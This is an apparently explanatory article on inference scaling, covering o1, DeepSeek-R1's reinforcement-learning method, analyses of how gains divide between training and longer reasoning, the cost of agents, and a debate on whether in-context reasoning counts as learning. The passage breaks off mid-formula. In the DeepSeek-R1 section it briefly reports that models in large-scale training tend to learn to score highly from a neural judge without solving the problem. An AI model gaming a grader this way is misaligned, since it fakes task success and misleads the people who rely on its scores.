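# Inference scaling and whether AI capability gains are moving from training to runtime

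## Training compute, inference compute and reasoning models

Inference scaling means improving an AI model's performance by using more computation each time someone uses it, rather than by training a larger model or training it for longer. It became central to the field in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose steeply with o1 and its successors, and researchers have disagreed since then about how much of the rise comes from training and how much from longer reasoning. A developer pays for a gain from training once, whereas longer reasoning costs money on every question. The balance between the two also affects how far a model can be said to learn while it works, and how suitable it is for laws to classify models by their training.

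### From training to use

The models discussed here are large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more of it. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce one token at a time. The network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of each possible next token.

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes it into a model that follows instructions. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a second model grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights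 to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. After post-training, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation it takes is called inference compute, runtime compute or test-time compute.

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and some laws set thresholds in the same unit. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes six FLOP per active weight in training and two at runtime. Pre-training then comes to about 3.3 ×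 10²⁴ FLOP, and an answer of 9,000 tokens to about 6.7 × 10¹⁴. Generating about five billion answers of that length would use as much computation as pre-training the model.

The average cost per use of a model is T/N + c, where T is the cost of training, N is the number of uses, and c is the cost of running the model each time. As N grows, T/N shrinks towards zero, while c stays the same. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared the choice between more training and more inference to the choice between giving an employee more years of education and giving them more hours on the task. However, as Ord noted, more pre-training usually goes with a larger model, which costs more to run, so some of the cost of training-led progress also recurs with every use.

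### Ways to spend more at runtime

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is a longer chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself on the way to an answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can give a number immediately, or it can first write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each line becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use the intermediate results to produce its final answer. A reasoning model is a model trained by reinforcement learning to make good use of a long chain of thought.

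Another way is to run the model many times on the same question and choose the most common answer. If five runs end in 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the system returns 12. Where answers are easy to check, for example by running a set of tests on a computer program, the system can keep only those that pass. The runs are independent, so they are easy to carry out in parallel, but no run can use the results of another.

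Search works on partial answers. In the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, the model proposes several first moves, among them 8 + 8 = 16, which leaves 4, 7 and 16, and 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 7. A second model, or a scoring rule, rates the positions, and the system extends the promising ones. Only the second of these moves leads to a solution, (7 − 1) × 4 = 24. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried a version of this called Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but had difficulty training with it. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and a model that reliably scores half-finished reasoning proved hard to build. They concluded that search can improve answers at runtime if a good scoring model already exists, but that using it to improve the model round after round remained a significant challenge.

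### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. The company released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The main evidence in the announcement was o1's performance on the AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems according to the main text and 9.3 percent according to the appendix. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

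The announcement combined several of the methods above, and one of its examples shows how much selection helped. OpenAI trained a variant of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs, chose 50 using test cases and a scoring function, and scored 213 points. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With the same weights but 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

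The best-known part of the announcement is a two-panel chart of o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME. The left panel plots accuracy against train-time compute, which the accompanying text equates with the amount of reinforcement learning. The right panel plots it against test-time compute, or time spent thinking. Accuracy rises with compute in both panels. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

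On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions: 1, 2, 3. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications: 1, 10, 100. A straight rising line on such a chart therefore means

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b percentage points. Suppose accuracy is 20 percent at one unit of compute, 40 percent at ten and 60 percent at a hundred. The first step up costs nine extra units, the second costs ninety, and a third of the same height would cost nine hundred. Drawn on an ordinary axis, those results would look like a curve going flat. The line also has to bend eventually, since no model can score above 100 percent.

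Because the compute axis has no numbers, a reader can see that more compute helped but not how much compute each dot represents, though Ord has since tried to recover more from the slopes of the two lines. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) also notes that another team got similar curves by running ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and keeping the best result. Between roughly 20 and 80 percent accuracy, those curves looked much like o1's. Ord guessed that o1 does better than this kind of brute force, but there was not enough information in the published chart to tell.

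### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI kept its training method private and showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of how it was made. DeepSeek published an expanded version of the description in *Nature* later that year. The description begins with R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained from the DeepSeek-V3 base model using only reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions to copy.

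Each training step used 32 questions from mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, first its reasoning and then a final answer between set markers. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A compiler and a set of tests graded the programs. Another rule rewarded attempts that followed the required format, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge these problems because, in large-scale training, a model tends to learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

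The software then compared each attempt with the others in its group. With rewards r₁ to r₁₆, attempt i receives an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and format doesn't affect the reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, with limits on how far a single update can go. The most informative problems are those the model solves in some attempts and fails in others, because if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero.

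DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and a vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. Responses grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The added text included checks, corrections and fresh starts. Guo and colleagues found five to seven times as many words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" as at the start. In effect, training led the model to use more compute at runtime, because longer attempts were more often right.

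The researchers capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200, then doubled the cap. Accuracy and average length both jumped at that point. The lower cap had apparently been limiting accuracy, though the weights were also changing and the experiment was not designed to separate the two effects.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It trained again on about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems with correct solutions, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. R1 also solved 75 percent of the 2025 exam, which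 is a useful check because some of the 2024 problems could have leaked into the training text.

This training was cheap by industry standards. DeepSeek reported 147,000 hours of GPU time for R1-Zero and R1 together, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, excluding the cost of the base model. *How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reasoning training. The Decoder's report on that analysis, *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, puts the corresponding cost at roughly $1 million and compares R1's reasoning training with the largest complete training runs of the time, which used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at the higher estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the reasoning stage used only about a fifth of the computation that the rule of thumb above gives for V3's pre-training.

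R1's reasoning increased its compute use at runtime. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek's researchers then let GPT-4o vote over 16 attempts, which used more tokens in total than R1 did, and its score barely changed. They inferred that extra tokens help little when a model cannot go back and correct itself. That seems right for voting, but GPT-4o came from a different company and pre-training run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

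DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models. This process, called distillation, can store in a smaller model's weights some of what a larger model worked out at runtime. The smaller models were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, trained on the same 800,000 samples without reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, compared with 47.0 percent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. The samples averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so the smaller models also learned to write long chains of thought. Each token took less compute to produce, but the models still needed many tokens to reach an answer.

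| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt (%) | AIME 2024, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 52.7 |

### Weights and tokens

Both models have since been replaced, and their successors let users set the amount of reasoning. OpenAI lists levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and bills the hidden reasoning tokens as output. Anthropic's equivalent page, *Effort*, describes five levels for the Claude models and states that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain by "high", the third level.

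A setting of this kind makes it possible to hold the weights still and vary the tokens. The headline results for o1 and R1 vary both. Write S(W, n) for the score of a model with weights W that spends n tokens on each problem. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent compares S(old weights, few tokens) with S(new weights, many tokens), and two other quantities are missing: the new weights with few tokens, and the old weights with many. With the first of these, the gain divides into two parts:

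S(new, many) − S(old, few) = [S(new, few) − S(old, few)] + [S(new, many) − S(new, few)].

When a model scores higher after training that also lengthens its chain of thought, the gain can be divided into two parts. The first is what training adds at an equal number of tokens, and the second is what the longer chain of thought adds once training is complete. The division can change if the comparison instead starts by giving the old weights many tokens, because the model before this training may waste most of the extra tokens.

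## How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning, and what it costs

Ord made this division for a commercial model in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), using Epoch AI's test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training, so his "base model" is a finished chat model rather than one that has only been pre-trained. The assumption is plausible because Anthropic had called 3.7 without extended thinking an upgraded version of 3.5. If the upgrade included other improvements, reinforcement learning would account for even less of the gain.

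Epoch had run the newer model at several levels of reasoning. Its scores rise in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Ord extended this line down to the number of tokens the older model used and measured how far the older model's score fell below it, a gap he called the RL boost. On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the RL boost was 6 percentage points, and chains of thought up to 30 times as long added another 28. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 28 of the 34 points, or 82 percent.

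| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exam in the style of the AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Some of the mock AIME scores are close to one end of the scale, so the straight line exaggerates the split there. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the RL boost was still much the smaller part of the gain.

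In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier divided the gain for the same two models roughly in half. They converted each score into the amount of pre-training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. By this measure, reasoning was equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute, with a range from 1 to 100. The newer model showed a gain of about 3.2 times with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied that by about 3.2 again.

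But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, as Ho and Berg pointed out. Ord's line allows a rough correction. On MATH level 5, a gain of 28 points for a thirtyfold increase works out to about 19 points per tenfold increase, or nearly 6 per doubling. Ho and Berg's method credits those points to training, which would raise training's share of the 34 points from 6 to about 12. That explains much of the disagreement, and the difference in units may explain the rest.

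### The missing comparison

Neither analysis includes S(old, many), the older model's score with equally long chains of thought, so we can't tell how much of the 28 points longer reasoning would have added without the new training. If the older model could use 30 times the tokens as well as the newer one does, longer reasoning alone would have raised its score by 28 points, and training would account for only the other 6. If the older model gained nothing from the extra tokens, training alone would still add 6 points, but the other 28 would require both training and longer reasoning. In that case, 82 percent of the gain would still carry a recurring cost, but a company could not have had that part of the gain without the training. Ord's account is closer to this second case, since he describes reinforcement learning as teaching the model to make productive use of longer chains.

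The closest evidence comes from much smaller models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on 120 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions could write up to 8,192 tokens. The base model wrote about 3,250 tokens on average and solved 10.0 percent of the problems, while the trained version wrote about 6,500 and solved 19.3 percent. The researchers then tried to make the base model reflect more by inserting the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, and accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. In another variant, they inserted the word whenever the base model ranked it among its five most likely next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word almost six times per response.

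Zhang and colleagues recovered 90 percent of the gain with a different intervention. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The substitutions made up about 4 percent of the text and nearly doubled its length. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from steering base models towards steps such as checking or backtracking, using the trained model's internal activity to choose when. This closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base and trained models when the trained model had learned through reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent when it had learned by distillation.

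Base models can evidently carry out most of the necessary steps, and reinforcement learning makes them better at choosing when to do so. In these small models, the gain from longer chains therefore comes from training and runtime together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable and may have been able to use more of the extra tokens without further training.

On some kinds of task, parallel attempts are a poor substitute for longer reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on tasks that require many steps in a row. It found that a majority vote over short answers helped slightly, but much less than a chain of thought with the same total number of tokens. Parallel attempts have done better in mathematics, where a single final answer is easy to vote on.

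### New abilities or better odds

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several families of models by whether they solved each problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, one base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9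 percent more of a mathematics benchmark than its trained counterpart. The researchers concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had even lost some.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that when an automated checker also requires correct reasoning, a trained model outperforms its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

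*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also provides direct evidence of new abilities. It describes programming tasks that the base model never solved in any of its attempts. Training first rewarded programs for each test they passed, then only for passing all of them. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

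Better odds on each attempt would still be valuable, because the model is trained once, while extra attempts use more compute on every problem. In Zhang and colleagues' larger run, the trained model solved 19.8 percent of the problems in one attempt, and the base model needed four attempts to solve 20.8 percent. Based on their average lengths, the trained model's single attempt used about 6,500 tokens and the base model's four used about 13,000. The base model would also need a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. By 256 attempts, both models solved about 61 percent.

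### Trading reinforcement learning for inference

Ord next asked what happens when developers do more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, he compared the slopes of the two panels in OpenAI's o1 chart. Both horizontal axes appear to cover a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which Ord rounded to half the inference slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a rise from 20 to 80 percent takes

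60 ÷ 15 = 4 orders of magnitude,

or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, against 100 times more inference. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning by R has the same effect as multiplying inference by √R, so a tenfold increase in the former matches about a threefold increase in the latter.

Because the slope is in an exponent, small errors in reading it change the estimate greatly. The estimate falls from 10,000 to about 4,300 with the unrounded slope of 16.5 points, and to 1,000 with a slope of 20 points. Ord found some support in a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, where accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude of training. He also noted that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support because Ord had no independent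 figure for how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

Poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a tiny part of training. If it costs 1 percent as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two stages cost the same, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, which is a 5.5-fold rise. Ord combined his exchange rate with estimates of how training compute trades against inference compute, and estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

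Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that, for tasks a model can already solve, spending more on inference is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But it added that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks solvable that no amount of inference could have solved before, though these tasks tend to need long outputs too. Its main objection to the exchange rate was that it rests on little evidence, just a few points on a chart without numbers, from a time when OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient. In one later study, a newer training algorithm had more than twice the slope of the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so the improvement may not carry over. If it did, the two slopes in Ord's comparison would be about equal, and 100 times more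 reinforcement learning would give about the same gain as 100 times more inference.

### What agents cost

The extra spending on longer reasoning may still be small compared with the cost of paying a human to do the same work. The main data on this come from METR, which tests AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps). METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

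Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), used a METR chart of time horizon against spending. He found two points for each model: where the cost per hour of human work replaced was lowest, and where further spending barely lengthened the horizon. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. At the second point, hourly costs rose to $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence of an exponential rise. He warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower.

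The cost of running an AI agent can also rise because it takes on larger tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by Redwood Research, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that need a higher cost ratio, which is the agent's cost divided by the human's cost for the same task. Suppose an agent costs $3 to run on a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour, and its successor costs $30 on a ten-hour task. The cost rises tenfold, but the ratio stays at 2.5 percent. If the successor instead cost $60 on the one-hour task, the ratio would be 50 percent, and progress of that kind would soon make agents more expensive than people. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a similar ratio, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

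A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data estimated the cost of each run from its token count. In successful runs on tasks close to each model's own time horizon, current models cost around 3 percent as much as a human, with no upward trend in this ratio across generations. The reanalysis also calculated how long a task each model could complete at least half the time without exceeding a spending cap. With caps ranging from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost, this task length doubled about every three months, almost exactly as fast as with no cap.

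According to the same reanalysis, Ord's figures were so much higher because Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its time horizon by the length of that horizon. That budget also has to cover much longer tasks, because successes on them help raise the horizon. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, whereas its typical successful run on a task of that length cost $1.29. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies this much can create or hide a trend, so the run-by-run figures are the better guide.

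These ratios probably understate the cost of agents somewhat. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that need few tokens, and a buyer also pays for the failures. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success doubles from about 3 percent of the human cost to about 6 percent, not counting the cost of checking the work. Including failures raised the ratios noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend. METR's data also do not separate input tokens from the more expensive output tokens, and the software around the models changed from one generation to the next. These problems cast more doubt on the 3 percent figure than on the absence of a trend.

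The cost of a fixed task also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a set level of capability drops very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year at that rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a yearly fall of 5 to 10 times, although it drew partly on Epoch's data.

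Better chips explain only a small part of this fall in price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year. The rest must come from other sources, such as distillation into smaller models, more concise reasoning, more efficient software and price competition. Epoch cautioned that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly. Users still pay for longer reasoning each time, but the price of any particular result soon falls.

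### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

Ord ended his October 2025 essay on reinforcement learning by suggesting that cheap reinforcement learning might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5. After that, he thought, companies might no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence, and would have to give models more time to reason instead.

Capabilities have kept rising quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-5 Pro held the record in October 2025 with 150.3, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 by June 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, gives the latest record as 174, near the top of the range that Epoch's trend implied for November. The comparison is approximate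 because Epoch's *Our latest work* lists a change in the index's statistical method that month.

These records do not refute Ord on their own, since he expected longer reasoning to improve scores. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index uses each model's best result across settings. The index therefore combines gains from training with gains from longer reasoning. A fairer test is whether models that answer quickly have improved too.

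| Less reasoning | Index score | More reasoning | Index score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 143.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 15.1 |

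OpenAI's quick models gained 14 points between November 2024 and May 2026, almost as much as the 16 points that separate o1 from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Instant scores slightly higher than o1. The comparisons between quick and reasoning models do not hold the weights fixed, so the gaps reflect differences in training as well as in tokens. The quick models also improved more slowly if measured from GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning that had already scored 137.6 in February 2025. From there they gained only about 5 points a year, close to the pace before reasoning models, so much of the acceleration since 2024 probably depends on longer chains of thought. Still, the quick models' gains suggest that models have kept becoming more capable per token.

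Other results are consistent with this. GPT-5.2, which came out two months after the forecast, matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about an eighth of the tokens. Epoch AI also noted that the amount of reasoning a model can do in a single pass through its network, without writing intermediate steps, appears to be growing exponentially. Reinforcement learning does not seem to be driving that growth, though larger models may partly explain it.

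It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from additional training compute, because the leading companies rarely disclose how much they use. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The growth has not been steady. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI cut back for GPT-5. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The gains in models released since then could come from larger runs, better methods or both.

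Ord's figures allow for more growth than his conclusion suggests. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will take about 13 months to grow 5.5-fold, which is enough for ten times as much reinforcement learning. Each later tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would take about 17 months and, by his estimate, would improve performance as much as tripling the tokens used on every task.

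## Whether longer reasoning is a form of learning

Ord treats time and intelligence as alternatives when he forecasts that companies will give models longer to reason once they can no longer make them more intelligent. In people the two are hard to separate, because someone who spends a year on a problem usually knows more by the end and handles the next problem better. Whether the same is true of a model depends on what remains of its reasoning after it answers, and on the definition of learning.

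### Two definitions

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out a strict definition of learning. He wrote that a learning system has an update rule that permanently changes its weights so that it acts or predicts better afterwards, and that it can keep building new knowledge on old without an obvious limit. His examples include the human brain and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random weights and became an expert at board games by playing against itself. Byrnes also distinguishes knowledge from information, arguing that notes help a person keep track of things but that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert.

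Under the broad definition, a system learns if earlier experience improves its later behaviour, wherever it stores that experience. To include stored experience, the score S(W, n), for weights W and n tokens, becomes S(W, n, M), where M is stored material such as notes from earlier work. A gain that comes only from a larger n is not learning under either definition. A gain from M is learning only under the broad definition, because the strict one requires a lasting gain from W.

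The table applies both definitions to five cases. A model's context is the text it can read while it produces the next token.

| Case | What persists | Where | Broad sense | Strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over samples | Final answers, for the count | Outside the model | No | No |
| One long chain of thought | Intermediate results, until the answer ends | Context | Yes, briefly | No |
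| Notes within a long task | Summaries and plans, until the task ends | Context and working files | Yes | No |
| Memory files across sessions | Facts, instructions, procedures | Files that the model rereads | Yes | No |
| Weight updates during use | Changed responses to later inputs | Weights | Yes, if behaviour improves | Only if updates can keep building on one another |

Later steps in a chain of thought build on earlier ones, unlike the separate attempts in voting, where the hundredth is no better than the first. The system also keeps the network's activations, its internal results for each token, in the key-value cache. A model can pick up a new pattern this way while its weights stay fixed. Given a few sentences with their translations into an invented language, it can often translate another. Researchers call this in-context learning, and what the model has learned is normally lost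 when the system discards the context.

An agent that records an odd setting in a company's software in its notes or memory files can avoid the same mistake next week. Byrnes doubts that such records amount to knowledge. He imagines giving an adult from 30,000 BC a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks and asking for a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Every entry would depend on ideas the person had never met, so the database would become useful only after years of study. One commenter objected that textbooks also explain how facts connect, and that a system that keeps acquiring usable knowledge is learning, however it does so.

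Some methods fall between files and weights. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes training a small key-value cache on a document in advance and loading it whenever someone asks about that document. In an early trial, the researchers compressed a 128,000-token financial document into a cache 125 times smaller than usual. The model could complete any passage from the document but handled other kinds of request poorly. Such a cache is a lasting set of trained numbers, much like weights, so where it is stored hardly matters. It fails the strict definition because it has little room to grow.

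### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes argues that a model cannot learn deeply from its context because understanding has to be in the weights. He claims that a model can use a set of connected ideas fluently only if nearly all of them appeared many times in its training data. He cites the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on pre-training data, and reports that models do worse in unusual private codebases and fall back on familiar concepts when the work is very new.

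His second premise concerns depth. These models are transformers, networks that produce each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed for this token and for earlier ones, but it can't use anything from layer 7. Ideas that rest on one another therefore use up layers. A reader can't make sense of eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or of matrix multiplication without matrices. To take invented numbers, if a model has 100 layers and each unfamiliar concept needs 10 layers more than the one beneath it, a single pass can follow a chain of

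100 ÷ 10 = 10 new concepts.

A field with forty such concepts in a row would be out of reach.

Byrnes's third premise is that a model can't get past this limit by writing notes and continuing from them, because the next pass reads the notes with the same weights, as it would any other text.

Byrnes illustrates the argument with a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context, unlimited room for notes, and problems that go beyond the books. He predicts that it would fail. A human student would also find the first pages unintelligible, but after some weeks she would understand them because her brain would have changed. Even if she could send her notes back in time, her earlier self would still need those weeks. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

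A second thought experiment uses Anthropic head Dario Amodei's description of future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes expects that human geniuses sealed in such a place for the equivalent of a hundred years would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks language models with fixed weights would not, however long their contexts. He would expect less of a difference over a single minute, since people can't learn much in a minute either.

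Byrnes thinks that training a model on records of learning would not solve the problem. If a transformer were trained on the moves of a game-playing program as the program improved over a million steps, he expects it would copy the skills on record and then stop improving, because the transformer's activations would have to reproduce what millions of weight updates do in the other program. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of such updates.

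### Stored activations as temporary weights

A commenter named Alex replied that, for the next pass, there is no principled difference between a weight update and a change in the stored activations, since both affect what the network computes. When a model writes down an insight reached in its last layers, the text enters the first layer of the next pass. The early layers can then form a compact representation of the idea and store it in the cache for later use. Reinforcement learning could favour models that write explanations suited to their own early layers, detect when an explanation has failed, and try another. Alex agreed that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

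Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, give the comparison with weights an exact form. They prove, for the type of block in Google's Gemma models, that small changes to the block's weight matrices can reproduce the entire effect of a context. The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Suppose a layer multiplies a vector a by a matrix B, and the context changes a into a′. Without the context, the layer gives the same output if its matrix changes by

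ΔB = B(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ (aᵀa),

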